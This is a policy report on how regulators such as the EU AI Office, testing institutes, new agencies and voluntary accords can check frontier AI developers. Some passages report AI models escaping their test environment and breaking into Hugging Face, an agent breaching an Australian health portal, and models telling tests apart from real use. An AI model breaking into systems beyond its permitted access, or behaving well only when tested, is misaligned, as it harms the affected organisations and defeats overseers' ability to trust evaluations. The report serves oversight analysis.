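# Government regulators as a check on advanced AI development

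## What AI regulators are and what a check requires

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power over the organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. It can demand information from them, set or apply rules, and impose consequences on those that break them. Some of these bodies are new, such as the European Union's AI Office. Others are older agencies for data protection, employment or medical devices, which apply existing law to AI systems. Several governments also run AI safety or security institutes, which test models and advise ministers but usually cannot compel a company to do anything.

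### Laws, rules, standards and promises

A legislature passes a statute, such as the EU's AI Act of 2024, which creates duties and usually names the body that enforces them. Statutes tend to be general, so regulators or ministers fill in the detail through secondary rules, such as which form to file, by what date, and what counts as a serious incident. The publisher Tim O'Reilly argued in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a 2013 chapter of the book *Beyond Transparency*, that laws should fix goals, rights, authorities and limits, while regulations should hold the detail and be updated by officials much as programmers update code. In practice, people lose track of which layer a rule belongs to. O'Reilly tells of Gordon Bruce, who came from the private sector to be chief information officer of Honolulu and was told that the changes he wanted were against the law. Bruce asked to see the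 law and found that it was neither a law nor a regulation, but a policy that some official had adopted twenty years before.

Bodies of engineers and industry representatives write technical standards, which specify how to do things such as document a model or run a test. A standard has no legal force until a law or contract refers to it. Under the AI Act, for example, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty.

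Voluntary commitments bind developers the least. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. Unless a law prevents it, they can rewrite the framework whenever they like. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most risk management was still voluntary. Some commitments are only partly voluntary, though. California's 2025 statute requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In the EU, a provider of general-purpose models may decline to sign the official code of practice, but must then comply with its contents in another way, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

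### Before the harm or after it

Regulation applies before anyone gets hurt, whereas under liability a court orders whoever caused the harm to pay for it afterwards. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

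An AI developer's ability to pay for the harm it causes strongly affects its incentive to prevent that harm. If a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, the expected harm is $2 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $200 million, or $100 million if victims can prove their case only half the time. A $500 million precaution that removes the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society but would cost the company more than it saves.

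A developer knows far more about its model than any official does, which weakens the case for regulation. A regulator that guesses wrong will order useless precautions or miss necessary ones. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell modeled the weaknesses of both liability and regulation and concluded that using the two together is generally best. The case for acting beforehand is strong for the gravest AI harms, since compensation cannot bring back the dead, but the regulator would still know less than the developer.

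### Rules for algorithms and rule by algorithms

The phrase "algorithmic regulation" has two meanings. O'Reilly used it to mean government by algorithms. He wanted agencies to choose an outcome, measure it in real time, let algorithms make adjustments as data came in, and periodically check that the algorithms were working. His models were autopilots, spam filters and card companies' fraud detection systems. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, examined the idea more critically in *Algorithmic regulation* (2018). She defined it as decision-making systems that manage risk or alter behaviour by continually computing knowledge from data on the activity they regulate. A road toll that rises and falls with live traffic fits both meanings.

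Scholars also write of the regulation *of* algorithms, meaning ordinary law applied to software. In *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017), by Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken of the London School of Economics connect this to regulation by algorithm, since an algorithm that an agency governs with must itself be regulated for built-in biases. In this report, algorithmic regulation means rules for algorithms, such as a statute that makes a developer test its model, regardless of what software the official uses to read the results.

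### Frontier models, compute and evaluations

Older AI systems mostly did one task, such as sorting job applications. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and carry out tasks on a computer, and frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as those that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They chose "could" so that precautions would start before anyone knew whether a model had such abilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools, with little human intervention.

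To make such a model, developers run huge amounts of text, code and images through a network of simple computing units. They adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Legislators like to use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, though it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

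That requires an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers may give a model real software and count the security flaws it finds. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws. Testers may also run an uplift study, which compares how far people get on a task with the model's help and how far others get with, say, only the internet. Reassuring results need careful interpretation, because Bengio and colleagues also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in the laboratory may not carry over.

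### The harms at issue

The first concerns were about harms that were already happening. In his chapter of the London School of Economics collection, Leighton Andrews listed software with built-in human bias that decided who got a job, a loan or a prison sentence. He also listed the manipulation of news and advertising, and code that companies apparently wrote to deceive regulators about vehicle emissions. Unfair hiring software is typical of these harms. Each wrong decision hurts one applicant, and the decisions leave records, so an agency that arrives late can still compare outcomes across thousands of people and order a correction.

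More recent law also targets rarer and larger harms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. For instance, a model might break into a hospital's network or coach a novice through making a pathogen. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

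In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for that last scenario. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The break-in fell well short of the full scenario, but the damage came from a developer's own testing, with no customer involved, which is awkward to oversee for a regulator used to inspecting products on sale.

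### What a check requires

A regulator is a check on a developer if it can stop the developer from doing something it would otherwise do. To do that, the regulator must be able to see what the developer is doing, evaluate it, decide against the developer, and enforce that decision, all before the harm occurs.

A regulator needs to know which models exist, what they can do and how their makers use them, including facts a company would rather not disclose. Most countries are poorly placed to learn this. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

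A report is useful to a regulator only if someone there can tell whether it is wrong. That requires staff who understand models well enough to disagree with the engineers who built them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in the week before its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Deciding requires legal authority and the will to use it. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Officials may be unwilling to use these powers against a company that employs thousands of voters or supplies the army. They need not use them often, because the regulator has also done its job if developers expect a refusal and fix the problem first.

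A regulator's decision constrains a company when the company cannot ignore it, outlast it in court, or pay the fine and carry on. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines are large, but a company may still choose to pay if the model is worth more than the fine.

Some of these conditions appear in earlier work. Lodge and Mennicken describe any system of regulatory control as a combination of setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. Anderljung and colleagues ask for much the same in frontier AI: standards, visibility for regulators, and ways to ensure compliance. Neither list separates having information from being able to assess it, and an AI regulator can easily have information it can't assess. Both lists also omit timing as a separate condition, which matters far more for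 a pathogen than for hiring software.

This test is arguably too strict, because a weak regulator can still do good by making companies publish information. O'Reilly makes this argument about financial disclosure, which lets investors and private analysts police the market themselves, and several American states rely on the same idea. But the check then comes from the investors, journalists or courts who read the disclosures, and they too have to understand what they read and be able to act on it in time.

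### An invented case

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and immediately starts using it to write the company's own software. Nobody outside the company can use the model. In May, an evaluation shows that it can break into well-defended networks without human help. The company has no plans to sell the model, but a thief could copy the weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model could do damage through the systems it already has access to.

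A regulator might not hear of a model that a company keeps in-house. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), Zhang Ying, a writer for *Internet Law Review*, calls this a structural gap. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. Some American state laws reach somewhat further. Zhang notes that Illinois lists development among the activities that trigger its law, and that California's rules touch internal use through risk assessments, though the core disclosure duties apply only on deployment. An employee might also report a possible violation through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but there may be no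 violation to report if the Act does not cover the model.

If the regulator does learn of the result in June, it has the company's own test report. To find out whether that report understates the danger, its staff need access to the model and enough skill in attacking networks to interpret what they find. The regulator also needs the power to give a useful order. Refusing permission to release the model achieves nothing, because the company has not asked to release it. The useful orders would be to cut the model off from the internet, secure its weights, limit who may use it, or stop its use altogether. A regulator whose powers apply only when a model is put on the market can give none of these orders. A regulator that can give them must still get the company to obey while its lawyers appeal, and the model has already been in use for three months.

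The Hugging Face incident followed a similar timeline. According to Zhang on Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during testing in May and let training continue. The break-in happened in July. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, later complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

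### A short chronology

- Before 2023, AI falls mainly under sectoral rules: data protection, discrimination, medical device and consumer law. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, recall that in 2016 many people still thought self-regulation by technology companies adequate, and describe a turn towards independent oversight by 2021.
- In November 2023 Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes the same month.
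- In January 2024 the European Commission establishes the AI Office, and in August the AI Act enters into force, as the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) records.
- In August 2025 the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, but the Commission has to wait a year before it can enforce them.
- In September 2025 California enacts its frontier AI law. New York follows in December and Illinois in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.
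- On 2 August 2026 the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models take effect. On 24 August, Mätzler reports, the AI Office sends providers its first formal requests for information. EU legislators have meanwhile postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, hiring software among them, to December 2027.

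## Choosing what kind of public body to create

In most democracies, only a legislature can give a public body the power to make companies hand over documents, admit inspectors or pay fines. A president or minister can set up a new body much faster, but its staff then have to borrow powers from other agencies or rely on companies' goodwill. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. President Trump announced an AI task force five days after a lunch with technology executives, but it has no statutory authority. The form of a body also affects who can overrule it and how much it depends on the companies it oversees.

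### An office inside the executive

The European Commission created the EU's AI Office by a decision in January 2024, and the AI Act later gave the Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Office exercises those powers as a department of the Commission. It has no legal personality of its own, so a fine on a developer is formally a decision of the Commission, whose members are politicians nominated by national governments.

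The OECD notes that the Office also works with the European standards bodies, leads the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, and represents the Commission at the G7 and G20. The officials who check whether a developer has followed the code therefore also managed its drafting. They know the purpose of each clause, but they may be slow to admit that a clause does not work.

Under the Act, the Office in Brussels oversees the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most of the products that companies build with them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, shifted some supervision from national authorities to the Office on 27 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model inside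 it. The Office also oversees AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If a travel agency builds a booking assistant on the same model, a national authority supervises the assistant.

The exceptions are wide. National bodies still supervise the systems that police, border guards, courts and financial institutions use, certain other high-risk systems, and AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. If OpenAI sold a tool to the French police, the AI Office would supervise the model and a French authority would supervise the tool, and the two would have to determine together whether a fault lay in the model or the tool.

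Three groups advise the Office, and none of them can give a developer an order. The AI Board consists of member-state representatives, who coordinate their national authorities and try to keep their interpretations of the rules consistent. The Advisory Forum includes members from industry, start-ups, universities and civil society. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, who can formally alert the Office to a model they think poses a systemic risk. The panel probably matters most for frontier models, because an outside alert is harder for the Commission to suppress than an internal memo.

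This arrangement suits a technology that a few companies sell everywhere. One team of evaluators can serve 27 countries, and few developers would give up a market of about 450 million people to avoid an inspection. Its weakness is political, because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and a decision against one of them could become part of those negotiations.

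The Office also has to promote the industry it regulates. In May 2026, the European Commission's *European AI Office* listed one unit for regulation and compliance, one for AI safety, and four others for robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. The Office's tasks include raising European competitiveness and speeding up the adoption of AI. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission once had to both promote nuclear power and make it safe. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, largely because critics thought the old agency had put promotion ahead of safety. The Office's defenders can reply that working with developers teaches officials how models are made, which an agency that only enforced rules might struggle to learn.

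Ireland shows how the national half of the system can work. The government gave AI supervision to regulators that already knew their sectors, such as the Central Bank for finance and the Data Protection Commission for personal data, and designated 15 authorities in 2025. It also planned a central AI Office to coordinate them, share expertise and act as the contact point for the EU. Creating the office required an act of the Irish parliament, and the government aimed to open it by August 2026.

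A bank regulator already knows how lenders assess customers and can spot an unfair credit model more easily than a newcomer. But 15 authorities each need someone who understands AI, and a coordinator cannot force any of them to act. Because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, Ireland's data protection authority became their main privacy regulator for the whole EU, and other countries complained for years that it was slow. The AI Act avoids this bottleneck by having regulators in Brussels supervise the largest models and now many of the products built on them.

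### Institutes that test but cannot compel

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Its staff test models that developers agree to share, often before release, and report their findings to the developer and to ministers. The institute was not set up by statute, so a government could close it without a vote in Parliament.

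The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Later that year the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. In 2025 the government postponed the bill.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each new executive order can change its role in the government's plans. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release. The Treasury, the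 National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the scheme, and the NSA's director decides which models it covers. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role.

An institute of this kind is quick to set up, and developers may show more to testers who cannot punish them. Engineers can discuss an unfinished model frankly if what they say will not be used as evidence. The obvious drawback is that the company controls access. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), point out that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A developer worried about what testers might find can offer a weaker version of the model, allow less time for testing, or refuse access altogether.

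An institute also can't do much about a bad result. If its staff find that a model can break into hospital networks, they can tell the developer, tell a minister, and perhaps publish the finding, but they can't stop the release themselves.

A government could give a testing institute a legal right to see models without giving it the power to punish companies. The US National Transportation Safety Board has a similar role in aviation. It investigates air crashes and can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot fine or ground an airline, and the aviation regulator issues the orders. Companies might be less frank with such an institute than they are when access is voluntary, but the institute would no longer depend on their willingness to grant it.

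### Old agencies with new duties

Many governments have assigned AI regulation to an existing body. China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission on internet policy. In 2023 it issued rules on generative AI with six other departments, and it runs the filing system through which services reach the public. The agency already had lawyers, local offices and the power to make platforms remove content, so the rules could take effect about a month after publication.

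An existing agency also brings its existing priorities to AI. The Cyberspace Administration mainly controls what people read and write online, and the tests for its filing system concentrate on banned content. The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. So the agency has formidable power over a chatbot that discusses forbidden politics, but those rules give it little power over the in-house hacking model in the invented case above.

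New York made the more surprising choice of putting its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, creates the office and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The department has some relevant experience. It has enforced cybersecurity rules on financial firms since 2017, and its examiners are used to reading incident reports from companies with strong legal teams. They have no comparable experience of judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The state's attorney general can take developers to court.

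South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT administers the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The ministry can investigate companies and order corrections, but fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. Japan's AI law of 2025 set up a headquarters in the Cabinet under the prime minister, with every minister as a member. It can have officials look into harmful uses and advise companies, but the law has no penalties. India has no general AI statute. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws and propose a group of officials to coordinate the ministries.

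These existing agencies vary widely in how strong they are as regulators. China's has powers that no Western body would get, while Japan's and India's arrangements are closer to policy committees. All of them started quickly and rely on people who have spent their careers in other fields. This works tolerably well for harms that resemble the agency's older work, such as biased lending. For the rarer dangers of frontier models, each agency needs new experts and has to keep AI from losing priority to its other duties.

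### A new regulator

Australia plans to create a new regulator specifically for AI safety. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), Parliament would put AI standards into law, and the regulator would enforce them on every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with what the developer intended.

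Unlike the AI Act, the plan covers security during a model's development as well as after it goes on sale. But it is still only a plan, and the government has promised financial penalties without saying how large they would be. The published definition of frontier AI, the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, is too vague for a company to know whether it is covered. Albanese called Australia a "first mover", although the EU could already fine developers.

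He has some reason for confidence, because Australia has done something similar before. It appointed an eSafety Commissioner in 2015, and since December 2025 that office has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 against companies, most of them based in California. A specialised regulator can get results from foreign firms that want to stay in the market.

The regulator's power to withdraw market access has limits. Losing Australia would cost a frontier developer much less than losing the EU. And if a company with no Australian customers ran an agent that broke into an Australian portal, the regulator would have no access to withdraw. The government would have to rely on criminal law instead, but it is unclear whether the original intrusion broke any Australian law. An official inquiry into the breach recommended that the government consider legal changes, including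 criminal law reform, and Albanese accepted its recommendations.

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) gives the fullest sketch of a new agency in the United States, in 16 design notes that its author calls tentative. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, suggests that Congress create a commission with a chair and perhaps five members, because several people deliberate better than one and bring more points of view. The commission could investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, write binding rules and impose civil penalties, and courts would review its decisions. It might have to report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation, in a public and a classified version.

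Two of the notes go beyond what regulators usually get. The commission would have explicit authority to issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. American agencies can already skip some normal rulemaking steps when they have good cause, but Sunstein wants Congress to spell the power out. The commission could then act on a model that turns out to be dangerous without waiting through a year of public comments. Sunstein also wants the commission to weigh costs and benefits when it writes rules. Weighing them guards against pointless burdens, but it is hard to do for a disaster whose probability nobody can estimate.

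Sunstein leaves open whether AI companies should fund the commission and whether they should need a licence from it. To keep political pressure out, he would prefer an independent agency, whose leaders the president cannot dismiss without good cause. But he says that the Supreme Court has recently all but abolished that form, except for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others. The fallback would be a public promise by the president not to remove members without cause. No court could enforce such a promise, and a president angry enough to dismiss a commissioner might not feel bound by it.

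A new regulator has one job and can hire for it, which the older agencies cannot match. But it takes years to set up and will spend its early years learning what the companies already know. It will also get most of its information and many of its recruits from the single industry it regulates. Neither Australia's regulator nor Sunstein's commission existed in December 2026, so comparing them with a working office in Brussels somewhat favors them.

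### An industry-funded body under state supervision

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and hears appeals.

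Under Hassabis's plan, as the Council on Foreign Relations article describes it, developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

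A private body is attractive because industry money lets it pay more for the frontier testing experts whom governments struggle to hire. It can also change a test without a vote in Congress. The plan would eventually make membership compulsory, which addresses the usual complaint about self-regulation, that members can leave when the rules go against their interests.

Much of the difficulty lies in that last step. The June executive order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, so a binding version would almost certainly need a law. Until Congress passed one, developers could decline to take part, as they can with the British and American institutes. American courts have also begun to question how much power a private body may hold. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.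 An AI body that wanted to block a release could face the same challenge, and a government agency's review would take up some of the 30 days.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think the form could work, but they list five problems to settle first, starting with money. Credit rating agencies took fees from the companies whose bonds they graded, and public trust in their grades collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members more board seats than industry members. Critics still worry that public members pick up conflicts of interest over time and drift towards the industry's view.

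The second problem, which has no parallel in regulating stockbrokers, is that an AI testing body would be a target for foreign spies. It would hold unreleased models from every leading developer, along with notes on the most dangerous things they can do. Putting the body under the intelligence agencies would protect these secrets but could turn a public watchdog into a branch of national security. If the body avoided sensitive tests, the United States might first learn about a dangerous ability from an adversary.

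The other three problems are legitimacy, access and measurement. Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by companies as the judge of international standards, and the public may not trust a body that ignores jobs and privacy. Without guaranteed access, testers see only what companies choose to show them. The science of testing is also immature. Models become too capable for existing tests to measure, published scores often omit uncertainty estimates, and a certificate may mean little two months later if the system has changed.

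Their main remedy is to separate the jobs of writing standards, building test equipment and testing models. Industry would not fund the people who define "safe", but companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. This division is sensible, but the agency supervising the industry body might be unable to check its findings. The SEC can supervise FINRA because it has its own examiners and decades of experience with securities. No American agency has a comparable record with frontier models.

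### A task force and a set of promises

Two months after that review became public, the administration chose a lighter option, a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Later announcements list SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX owns xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and in a September poll 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

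Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
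- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

On paper, this covers some ground that statutes miss, because the signatories promised to monitor models during training, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would apply. The company in the invented case would have had to watch its hacking model from the start, and its board would have heard about it. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), called the approach in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open.

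The accord creates no legal duties and carries no penalties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex systems. Outside expertise is scarce, but his argument is hard to reconcile with the accord's third layer, which depends on outsiders inspecting those systems. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord's text leaves room for later laws. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

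Even a company that keeps its promise could avoid much scrutiny. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow question and publish the favourable answer. The objection holds even though Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

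The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is in charge of all this. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His deputies are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's technology chief. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members. The force answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, and has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of the deputies, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, is also investigating two of the companies the force has to work with.

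A task force like this can bring together senior people from several agencies, and companies will talk to the White House, but it can be dissolved as quickly as it was created. This one adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its first official act was to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

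The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories and the White House published a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance, a weaker commitment than the others, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

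A company that misses a deadline breaks no law and owes no fine. The deadlines are also easy to meet. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company writes its own minimum standards.

A company that broke its promise could face indirect consequences. The FTC has long treated broken public promises as potential deception of consumers, and Ferguson could try that argument here, though a missed board meeting would make a weak case. If a company wrote the audit into its published safety framework, its promise to the president would also become a duty under California law. The most likely consequence is bad publicity, followed by a stronger case for legislation. That matters to companies that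 want to avoid a statute, but only while they think Congress might pass one.

### The forms compared

The table rates each form on whether its legal design, as of December 2026, allows the body to see what a developer is doing, assess it, decide against the developer and enforce the decision. Ratings for bodies that do not exist yet assume legislators build them as proposed.

| Form | See | Assess | Decide | Enforce |
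|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive office with statutory powers (EU AI Office) | Strong for models on the market, weak for in-house ones | Partial: own evaluators and outside experts, but a small team | Partial: clear legal power under political leadership | Strong: fines and limits on market access |
| Testing institute (Britain, United States) | Partial: only what developers agree to share | Strong: testing is its main job | None | None |
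| Existing agency with added duties (China, New York, South Korea, Japan, India) | Varies: strong for public services in China, weak in India | Partial: experienced officials, mostly from other fields | Varies with the statute | Strong in China, weak in South Korea, none in Japan |
| New dedicated regulator (Australia's plan, Sunstein's commission) | Strong on paper | Unknown until it hires | Strong on paper; an American president could remove members | Strong in Sunstein's design; Australia has not set its penalties |
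| Industry-funded body under state supervision (Hassabis's plan) | Partial while voluntary, strong if compulsory | Potentially strong: it can pay for experts | Partial: it depends on industry money | None while voluntary, strong if a law makes clearance a condition of release |
| Task force with voluntary commitments (White House accord) | Weak: no legal right to information | Weak: companies choose their own auditors | Weak: no authority over a release | None beyond publicity |

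## Staffing, funding and protecting the body

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model tried to break into a well-defended test network 20 times and failed every time. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will still fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The developer would need 59 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. An official who doesn't know this may simply file the report instead of requesting more attempts and asking what tools the model had and whether the testers had removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

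*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three non-profit groups wrote an open letter to EU leaders pointing out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much compute a developer used and what its tests found. Checking them takes evaluators who know machine learning, hacking or biology, as well as computers to rerun the tests on and lawyers to obtain the records. It also takes leaders who can accept an unwelcome result without losing their budget or their jobs.

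### Headcounts and budgets

Stan put the staff of the EU unit that evaluates models at 36 in late July 2026. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of this unit and the unit for regulation and compliance at 71.

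The Commission has advertised about 40 more posts in these two units for 2027. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) makes the posts conditional on budgets the EU had yet to agree. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The German MEP Axel Voss wanted at least 200 in the two units.

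The workload is also growing. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission expected to need 53 more full-time staff to supervise the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus would assign to it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people.

Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The British institute has no law to enforce, so its technical staff can spend their time on models. The American centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*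 (2026), an Associated Press story. The United States therefore spends far less than Britain on testing models, even though it has most of the leading developers.

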